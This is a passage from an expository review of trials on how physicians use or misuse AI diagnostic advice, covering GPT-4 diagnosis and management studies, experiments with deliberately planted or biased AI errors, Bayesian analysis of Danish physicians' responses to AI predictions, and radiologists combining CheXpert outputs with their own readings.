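To the extent that this is true, the gap isn't evidence that physicians underuse good advice. A physician who pastes in the case, gets a mediocre answer and improves on it has used that answer sensibly. Comparing that physician with the best answer GPT-4 could have given measures poor prompting or a badly designed tool, and is weak evidence of how well the physician judges advice.

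It is hard to tell how much the wording mattered. The questions on each vignette already included instructions to list three diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, so a physician who pasted in everything would have sent GPT-4 much of what the researchers sent. This suggests the prompt can't explain the whole gap among physicians who copied and pasted. But Siden and colleagues didn't assess how accurate the replies were, so we don't know whether the replies these physicians received would have scored 90% or 75%.

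The explanations also call for different remedies. Goh and colleagues propose training physicians in prompting or building a prepared prompt into hospital software. Either might help a physician who asks poor questions, but would do little for one who reads a good answer and dismisses it. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, took up the question by changing how GPT-4 and physicians worked together on such cases.

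### Reasoning that physicians did not write down

The last explanation concerns the scoring. Chen suggested to Stanford HAI that once people feel they have the diagnosis, they may not "waste time or space" on explaining it. Experts also often can't say exactly how they reached a correct decision. Fatigue doesn't affect how GPT-4 fills in the boxes, and it had no one-hour limit for the set of cases.

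On the 19-point scale, the difference between 76% and 92% is about 3 points. A physician would lose more than that by leaving two of the six evidence boxes empty. So a physician could recognise the cholesterol embolism, order the right tests and still score well below GPT-4. If physicians lost those points because they didn't write down reasoning they had done, the gap would not be evidence that they underused GPT-4 or diagnosed less well than it did.

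Written reasoning still has some value in medicine, since colleagues who take over a patient need to know which diseases a physician considered and why. Physicians who list the evidence against their favourite diagnosis may also catch their own mistakes, which is the purpose of structured reflection. The physicians also knew that the questions asked for this evidence. Someone who left out an important opposing finding may have been short of time, or may never have noticed it.

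### What the conversations and scores cannot separate

The trial can't show how much each explanation contributed, because Goh and colleagues did not ask physicians for a diagnosis before letting them use GPT-4. Without that first diagnosis, nobody can calculate the rates of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues define.

The small average effect might also combine larger effects that partly cancel out. In an invented example, GPT-4 could add 5 points to physicians' average score by supplying diagnoses they missed and subtract 3 by suggesting wrong ones. This would produce the 2-point gain that Goh and colleagues found, but it would involve overreliance as well as underuse. The 92% score for GPT-4's best answers makes serious errors seem fairly rare, but physicians who typed short questions did not see those answers.

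Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes from this trial and others that a model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether physicians benefit from using it. The trial did not test why so little of GPT-4's accuracy carried over to the physicians. The conversations provide some direct evidence for both rejection and poor questioning. The prompt and unwritten reasoning are also plausible explanations, but they are inferred mainly from how the researchers set up the comparison. It is reasonable to conclude that physicians underused GPT-4 to some extent, but not that underuse accounts for the whole gap between 76% and 92%.

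### A sister trial in which GPT-4 helped

Much the same team ran a second trial at almost the same time and got a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient, including choosing treatments and tests, weighing risks, and taking account of what the patient wants. Often there is no single right answer. For example, if a 2-centimetre lump is found by chance in a hospital patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may suit someone who is unlikely to come back for an appointment, while repeated scans may suit someone who doesn't have long to live.

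The researchers randomly divided 92 physicians into two equal groups, one with GPT-4 and one without. Both groups could again use their normal resources, and each physician had an hour for up to five cases. This time the information arrived in stages, as it would in a hospital, and physicians couldn't change earlier answers. One case concerned a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. Physicians had to plan the first tests, decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner and arrange monitoring after discharge.

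For each case, a panel of five experts drew up a long list of reasonable answers and assigned points to them. Physicians lost no points for wrong answers. The irregular heartbeat case was worth 23 points, and the researchers published one response that scored 21 and another that scored 8. A physician didn't need to give every reasonable answer to provide good care, so a score of 40% can't be read as a pass or a fail.

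| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Answers from GPT-4 alone | 18 | 25 |
| Adjusted gain from access to GPT-4, in points (95% interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Adjusted lead of GPT-4 alone over physicians without it, in points (95% interval) | 16 (2 to 30) | 7.3 (−0.7 to 15.4) |

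(The scores are medians in the diagnosis trial and averages in the management trial.)

Physicians with GPT-4 scored clearly higher than those without it. They gained 7.3 of the 8 points that separated physicians without GPT-4 from GPT-4 alone, compared with 2 of 18 in the diagnosis trial. But there was no sign of complementarity, since physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. The interval for that comparison extends about 8 points in either direction, so the physicians could have improved on GPT-4's performance or made it worse.

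Wrong answers lost no points, so a response could score well and still contain dangerous advice. One of the researchers rated every response for possible harm, without knowing which group it came from. The researcher judged that 4.2% of responses written with GPT-4 had a high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 2.9% of those written without it. For a medium likelihood, the figures were 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it. Responses that could lead to severe harm were about equally common, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. This is some reassurance that the higher scores didn't come with more harmful advice, although it depends on one person's ratings.

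### Why GPT-4 might have helped more with management

The two results may differ less than they seem to. The diagnosis trial was smaller, and its interval of −4 to 8 points includes the 6.5-point gain from the management trial. The effects differ by about 4.5 points, which chance could easily produce. The two scales also measure different things, so a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on the other. It would be premature to conclude that physicians use AI well for treatment and badly for diagnosis.

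The management trial also provides evidence against that conclusion. Some of its questions asked for a diagnosis, such as the possible causes of a lump in the lung. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 56.8% on these questions, compared with 45.8% for those without it. After adjustment, the gain was 12 points, with an interval from 3 to 21. So GPT-4 helped physicians with diagnostic questions that were part of a larger decision.

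If the difference is real, the scoring could explain some of it. Language models tend to produce long lists of considerations, and the management rubric gave points for reasonable ones without subtracting any for bad ones. Longer responses scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the gain from GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7, so length seems to account for a good part of the gain but not all of it. The adjustment could also remove some real benefit, because a physician who adds a useful step from GPT-4's output, such as speaking to the family, will write more.

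Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each management case. The researchers suggest that consulting it may have made them pause to think about the patient. That could be useful in itself, but the extra time probably had little effect on scores. Each additional minute was associated with only 0.6 more points, and physicians with GPT-4 still scored 5.4 points higher after adjusting for time. To separate the effect of thinking time from that of the advice, the researchers propose adding a comparison group of physicians who are told to stop and reconsider without any AI.

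Another possible reason is that management advice less often requires physicians to admit they were wrong. A physician who has diagnosed narrowed arteries must abandon that answer to accept cholesterol embolism, while one planning care after surgery can add a test or a conversation with the patient and keep the rest of the plan. This would fit Rodman's observation that physicians resisted GPT-4 when it contradicted them. But nobody has tested this explanation in these trials, and some management advice does force a choice, such as whether to prescribe a blood thinner.

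Access to GPT-4 produced the clearer gain on management cases, the opposite of what the physicians' opinions would have suggested. The physicians Siden and colleagues interviewed generally disliked GPT-4's answers on management, which they found too broad and insensitive to the particular patient and hospital. They said they relied more on their own experience for such cases. On each management case in the trial, between two and five physicians with access to GPT-4 did not use it.

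## Physicians shown deliberately wrong AI advice

Physicians in the diagnosis trial gained little from GPT-4, although its best answers were very good. A capable model may not give enough bad answers in a short experiment to show how physicians respond to them, so some researchers plant errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians with access to flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice contained no planted errors.

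### Three planted errors in six cases

The trial ran from June to August 2025. The physicians had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult a recommendation for each one from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, as well as their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

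*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that worsens during the day. A blood test finds antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited results from an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had never been given.

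A physician could have caught this error by noticing that the antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis or by looking for the electromyogram and not finding it. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The ALS example fits that description, but a hurried reader who assumed the electromyogram was a real result would have had some reason to believe the advice.

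| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

*Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a reasoning score that closely follows the rubric from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, where physicians could lose many points for leaving evidence boxes empty. Empty boxes can't explain the result in *Trust or Verify*, because physicians given flawed advice also named the right disease less often.

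These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed group had good advice on three of them. If the planted errors did no harm on those three, the 14-point difference comes entirely from the other three, where the loss would be about 28 points per case. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who didn't read the flawed advice couldn't be misled by it, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

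### Harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice

Both groups had AI advice, but the comparison group's advice contained no errors. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice, and only the harm counts as overreliance. Suppose physicians get 60% of a set of cases right alone, 90% with good advice and 60% with bad advice. The two groups with advice would differ by 30 points, even though physicians did no worse with bad advice than alone.

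The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by the same team, found that trained physicians gained from access to GPT-4o, so the flawed group could have missed out on a lot of help. Across all six cases, that group might even have done better than physicians with no AI, because half of its advice was good.

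Nor does the trial measure what the course achieved. As Bihorac points out, everyone took it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. All we can tell is that 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output, left physicians open to errors that their teachers thought they should catch. (In a follow-up by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.)

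### A biased model and an unaided baseline

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how clinicians performed alone as well as with AI. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They did two cases alone, then six with predictions from an AI model that read the X-rays.

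The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six cases. For the other three, the researchers used a model with a built-in bias. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* describes three versions of it. One always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

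Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). The drop is much better evidence of overreliance, because clinicians did worse with the biased predictions than with none. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

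The results with the standard and biased models differ by 14.2 points, almost the same as in Qazi's trial. About four-fifths of that gap is harm from the biased model, and one-fifth is the loss of the standard model's help. But the split could easily be different in Qazi's trial, since good advice from GPT-4o may have helped physicians more than the standard model did here.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, which is to show clinicians what a model's prediction is based on. US regulators have asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. About half of the participants saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The biased models' heatmaps marked areas unrelated to the disease. Those for pneumonia highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, and Axios' *AI guardrails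 can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that those for heart failure highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these explanations to be obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

The heatmaps mostly didn't help. Accuracy with them was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the 2.3-point improvement over the biased model alone could be due to chance (interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain). In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour suggests this is because clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Someone who sees colour over the collarbones and spine has to work out that the model has picked up the patient's age, and then that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

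### Wrong labels and visible outcomes

Clinicians in those two experiments never learned how their patients fared. In practice, physicians can sometimes discover that a tool is wrong by seeing who recovers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do, using two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients with a fictional disease, one at a time, and decided whether to treat each one with a fictional drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

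The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both kinds of patient in the first experiment and didn't work for either in the second. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
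| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians followed the labels and withheld a useful drug from almost half of the "low sensitivity" patients. In the second, they followed the labels and often gave a useless drug, which they came to believe worked.

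Physicians could see evidence against the labels, but it was not striking. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom 12 recovered. Both recovery rates are about 70%, but a physician who wasn't keeping count could easily have missed this, and chance would have made the rates differ for many participants. Following the labels also reduced the evidence physicians saw. In the second experiment, they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, so they had few chances to notice that such patients usually recovered without treatment.

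Some participants may also have misunderstood the rating. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This misunderstanding could explain why physicians thought a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it about 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer clearly predicted how closely they followed the labels, so stated trust was again a poor guide to reliance.

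The task was much simpler than medicine. Participants knew nothing about a patient except the label, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. With so little else to go on, participants could reasonably start by believing the labels. The experiments also relied on participants to report their own profession on an online survey platform, and had no group that received the same labels from another source. An earlier version with ordinary internet users didn't emphasise AI and found the same pattern, so physicians might have followed labels from a laboratory or a colleague just as closely.

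### The same advice from an AI or a radiologist

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

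Radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it. This looks like algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because an algorithm gave it. But their diagnoses were about as accurate whichever label they saw, and wrong advice did similar damage under both. The other physicians showed no clear preference in their ratings or their diagnoses. If a hospital had only surveyed its radiologists, it might have worried that they would ignore an AI, when they were in fact as likely to be misled by it as by a colleague. (In a later Danish experiment, the AI label did change how much physicians used a piece of evidence.)

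Participants had some sense that the wrong advice was worse. Radiologists in particular gave it much lower ratings, and both groups were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong. But for many of them, these doubts weren't enough to change the diagnosis.

Gaube and colleagues also found that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, while 28% and 17% never did. This is weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently more gullible than others. If every radiologist had an even chance of going wrong each time, 25% would go wrong twice and 25% not at all, which is close to the observed figures. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so the figures also include physicians who would have been wrong anyway.

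### How planted errors differ from a model's own

Researchers who plant errors can collect many more cases of wrong advice and randomly decide who sees them, which makes it much clearer that the errors caused the harm. Chanda and colleagues, who left their dermatology assistant's own mistakes in place, describe their estimates of harm as imprecise because the assistant was seldom wrong.

The drawback is that the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in half the cases in Qazi's trial and a quarter in Gaube's. If a planted error lowers performance on a case by about 28 points, an AI that was wrong once in 20 cases would lower the average by only 1.4 points compared with perfect advice. Compared with working alone, clinicians in Jabbour's study gained 2.9 points with the standard model and lost 11.3 with the biased one, so they would break even if about 20% of their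 cases came with biased predictions.

These calculations rest on the doubtful assumption that people react to each error the same way no matter how common errors are. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A physician who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may check even less carefully, so each error could do more damage when errors are rare.

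How often experts change their judgements also complicates comparisons between studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But they switched to the AI's answer only 67 times in all, so more than half of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

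Another difference is that researchers can plant errors in cases most physicians would solve easily, whereas a model's own errors may be more common on cases physicians also find hard. Chanda's data fit this. Before seeing any advice, physicians were right in 73% of the decisions where the assistant was also right, but in only 52% of those where it was wrong. Planted errors may therefore exaggerate how often physicians start with a correct answer that wrong advice could change. But physicians who do get a hard case right may be less sure of themselves and more easily swayed by wrong advice.

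Planted errors are also difficult to make as plausible as real ones. Physicians may catch a crude error when they would miss a real one in practice, and they may not be at fault for following a very subtle one. One solution is to test the errors on other doctors first. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports an intensive care simulation in which researchers piloted the cases this way and found 93% agreement on which recommendations were safe. Such agreement makes it harder to argue that participants who follow an unsafe recommendation could not have known better.

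AI errors can be very convincing even when nobody designed them to be. Chanda and colleagues' assistant sometimes cited a passage that was about the right disease or drug but didn't establish its answer. This may be why physicians so often gave up a correct answer when they saw support for a wrong one. The invented electromyogram in Qazi's trial could have had a similar effect, but a physician could catch it by checking the case notes. Rejecting a real passage that doesn't support the answer takes closer reading.

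Clinicians also follow machine errors that researchers did not plant. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

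## Danish physicians shown the same evidence as a test result or as an AI prediction

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians evidence about patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Some saw the evidence as the result of a familiar urine test, and others saw it as an AI prediction with the same stated accuracy. This let the researchers measure how much weight the advice deserved before anyone knew whether it was wrong, which they couldn't have done by planting errors in it and seeing whether physicians followed it. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the evidence was presented as an AI prediction. But when they saw the AI's prediction alongside a test result that it already included, they responded almost as if the two were separate pieces of evidence.

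### Six patients and one piece of evidence

Bacteria cause most urinary tract infections, and antibiotics treat them. Other conditions that antibiotics don't help, such as fungal infections, have similar symptoms. A laboratory culture can usually show whether a patient has a bacterial infection, but it takes two to four days, so physicians often have to decide from the patient's symptoms and a dipstick, a test strip dipped in the urine. The experiment used the part of the dipstick that detects white blood cells.

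Huang and colleagues ran the survey in late 2025. They invited every primary care clinic in Denmark without mentioning AI, and the physicians in the final sample came from about a fifth of those clinics. Each physician read six vignettes about women aged 22 to 35. For each woman, the physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The physician then saw a randomly chosen positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

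For 193 physicians, the result came from a dipstick. The other 179 read that it came from an AI tool that predicts the culture result from the patient's medical records and a dipstick. The tool was hypothetical, and the researchers asked physicians to assume that it had clinical approval. Both groups read that their source had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

### How far the evidence should have moved them

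Sensitivity is the share of infected patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients who test negative. Suppose a physician thinks each of 200 patients has a 50% chance of infection. Of the 100 infected patients, 80 test positive and 20 test negative. Of the 100 uninfected patients, 40 test positive and 60 test negative. Infected patients account for 80 of the 120 positive results, so a positive result should raise the physician's estimate to 67%. They account for 20 of the 80 negative results, so a negative result should lower it to 25%.

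Bayes' rule gives the answer for any starting estimate:

Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. For a negative result, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3. A physician who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should raise the estimate to 33% after a positive result and lower it to 8% after a negative one. The negative result is stronger evidence because it divides the odds by three, while the positive result doubles them.

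Most studies of reliance have no such benchmark and judge people by outcomes, so a sensible decision can count as an error. Huang and colleagues could instead take each physician's own first estimate, apply the stated accuracy, and calculate what the second estimate should be, even if the first was too high. But these patients have no true diagnosis, so nobody can count cases of overreliance or underuse. The experiment measures how much weight physicians gave the evidence, which affects how often they make either error.

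The benchmark is slightly less exact for the AI than for the dipstick. The vignettes mentioned each woman's age, prescriptions and any diabetes, and the AI's prediction drew on medical records that would contain the same facts. A physician who had already taken those facts into account could reasonably discount the prediction a little. But this overlap is a poor reason to ignore the prediction altogether, because the records would also contain much that the vignettes left out.

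### The physicians who ignored the AI

Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points less than that after an AI prediction. Much of the gap came from a minority who hardly responded to the AI. Huang and colleagues classed physicians as non-adopters if they moved their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six vignettes. Non-adopters made up 34% of the physicians who saw AI predictions and 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

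Low expectations about accuracy don't explain this difference well. At the start of the survey, physicians guessed on average that dipsticks had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 50%, so the AI's stated accuracy was slightly better than what they expected from the test they used every day. Even among physicians who had underestimated the dipstick on both measures, those who saw the AI prediction moved 5.5 points less than those who saw the test result.

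The researchers linked the answers to national records to compare non-adopters with adopters. Non-adopters more often worked in clinics that relied heavily on phone consultations, which the researchers describe as outdated technology in Denmark, and less often in clinics that used microscopes a lot. Weaker evidence suggests that their clinics also held fewer email and video consultations. Non-adopters did not clearly differ from adopters in age, gender, familiarity with generative AI or how well their clinics prescribed antibiotics. The researchers checked 25 characteristics one at a time, so one or two of these links could be due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that the physicians who ignored the AI were either the best diagnosticians, who needed it least, or the worst.

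After finishing the six vignettes, physicians also explained in their own words what they had considered. Those who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it used more data than they had, were more likely to adopt it. Those who expressed general scepticism or complained that they couldn't see how it worked were less likely to. One wrote that it was "not a real tool but a computer program". Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish physicians very rarely face malpractice suits, so physicians in the United States might give different reasons. Some physicians may also have been justifying what they had already done.

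In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, advice influenced radiologists about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a colleague. The Danish result is consistent with this, because Huang and colleagues compared the AI with a physical test that physicians have used throughout their careers. Physicians may have discounted the AI because it was an AI or because it was new to them. A third group with an unfamiliar laboratory test could have helped separate these explanations.

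### Positive and negative results treated alike

Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight physicians gave to each kind of result. The weight is the exponent on the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so 1 means that physicians updated as much as the rule requires, and 0 means that they ignored the result. For the dipstick, the weights were close to correct, at 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones. For the AI, they were 0.87 for positive results and 0.55 for negative ones. Only the shortfall for negative results was too large to be chance.

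These weights imply the following estimates for a physician who starts at 50%:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick, all physicians | 68% | 23% |
| AI, all physicians | 65% | 35% |
| AI, adopters only | 71% | 30% |

With the AI, physicians changed their estimates by about 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally strong evidence. The researchers think training explains this. Danish physicians learn that a dipstick with no white blood cells helps to rule out an infection, so they don't need to work this out from the sensitivity and specificity. They had no such rule for the AI, and seeing its sensitivity and specificity was not enough for them to work one out.

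Physicians might instead have been reluctant to accept reassurance from an unfamiliar tool because they were afraid of missing an infection. Huang and colleagues reply that such caution should make physicians respond less to negative results than to positive ones, but the two responses were almost the same size. This favours their explanation but does not rule out the other. Negative results were stronger evidence, and a cautious physician who understood this could have discounted them just enough to make the responses equal.

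The adopters overreacted to positive AI results, giving them a weight of 1.26, and underreacted to negative ones, giving them a weight of 0.77. Part of the overreaction may come from how the researchers defined the group, because leaving out physicians who barely responded raises the average weight of those who remain. That exclusion can't explain the underreaction to negative results. *AI adoption in primary care* (2025), the plan the researchers registered before the survey, lists the comparison of positive and negative results only as a further analysis, so that comparison deserves a little more caution than the finding that physicians responded less to the AI overall.

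### A second result that added little or nothing

Physicians then read three more vignettes about patients with mild symptoms. For each patient, they saw an AI prediction and a dipstick result, which always matched. The researchers told 195 physicians that the AI had not used the dipstick result, which made the two independent. They told the other 177 that the AI had already used it, and repeated this below each dipstick result.

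For the second group, the dipstick was largely redundant. Suppose a physician starts at 50%, then sees a positive prediction from the AI, with the same accuracy as before, and a positive result from a dipstick with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%. If the two are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply (2 × 1.4 = 2.8) and the estimate should rise to 74%. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick result, only the AI's ratio counts and the estimate should be 67%.

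Physicians in both groups moved their estimates by about 21 points on average. If they had followed Bayes' rule, those with redundant results would have moved 7.3 points less than those with independent ones. Huang and colleagues call this correlation neglect, treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. The neglect persisted when the researchers excluded non-adopters, and also when they excluded physicians who thought they could interpret a dipstick better than the AI.

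Physicians responded in much the same way to independent and redundant pairs of results, which shows that they ignored the overlap. They did not treat all the results as redundant, however, because they gave redundant positive pairs too much weight (1.28). They gave independent pairs too little weight (0.76 for positive pairs and 0.57 for negative ones) and weighted redundant negative pairs about correctly (0.91).

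Individual physicians' prescriptions give better evidence of double-counting. Huang and colleagues compared cases with the same mild symptoms in which physicians saw a positive AI prediction, either alone or with a redundant dipstick result. Physicians prescribed antibiotics in 8% of cases with the prediction alone, and adding the dipstick raised this by about 8 percentage points. The comparison covers just 130 cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points. Physicians also always saw the prediction alone first, so some may have changed their habits as the survey went on.

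Physicians also seem to have prescribed more antibiotics because they gave negative AI predictions too little weight. Those who had planned to prescribe changed their minds 40% of the time after a negative dipstick, and 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI prediction. Across all negative results, the prescribing rate was 14% with the dipstick and about 4 points higher with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional prescriptions might have gone to women with real infections, but the evidence physicians had seen did not justify them.

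Such errors could increase or reduce prescribing, depending on the tool. This AI's negative results were more informative than its positive ones, so physicians who gave both equal weight underestimated the evidence against infection. If a tool had high specificity and low sensitivity, physicians who did the same would underestimate the evidence for infection and might prescribe too little.

### Radiologists and an AI reading the same X-rays

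The Danish physicians judged invented patients using a fictional tool. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, revised from a 2023 version), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found similar errors when they tested 227 professional radiologists with a real AI and real chest X-rays. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

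The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. Radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible abnormality, but it had no access to the clinical history. The main results cover two broad categories, hazy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

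The researchers wanted to compare a radiologist's judgement with and without the AI, but radiologists who read the same X-ray more than once might remember it. They therefore ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 read every X-ray in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. The researchers had no definitive diagnoses, so they measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

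By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists could use additional information, and they had some that the AI lacked.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would ignore an uninformative prediction, so uncertain predictions should not have made the radiologists worse.

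Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. A model in which radiologists only gave the AI too little weight could not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The exact weight is less certain than the general pattern, since the AI's weight was 0.53 in a model that allowed for the overlap but fitted the data worse. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis.

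The radiologists made these errors even though they had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension test before starting. Based on these results, Agarwal and colleagues favour giving some cases to the AI and others to radiologists, and only rarely having them work together.

### Why more trust would not correct both errors

An invented example shows how underweighting and double-counting interact. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray and estimates a 30% chance of the abnormality. The AI also gives 30%, entirely because of the same shadow. Its estimate adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%.

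A radiologist who neglects the overlap treats the AI's 30%, which is twice the usual rate, as further evidence of disease. Giving the AI full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 51%, while a weight of 0.26 raises it only to 35%. Giving the AI too little weight therefore reduces the error from counting the shadow twice, and persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more would increase it.

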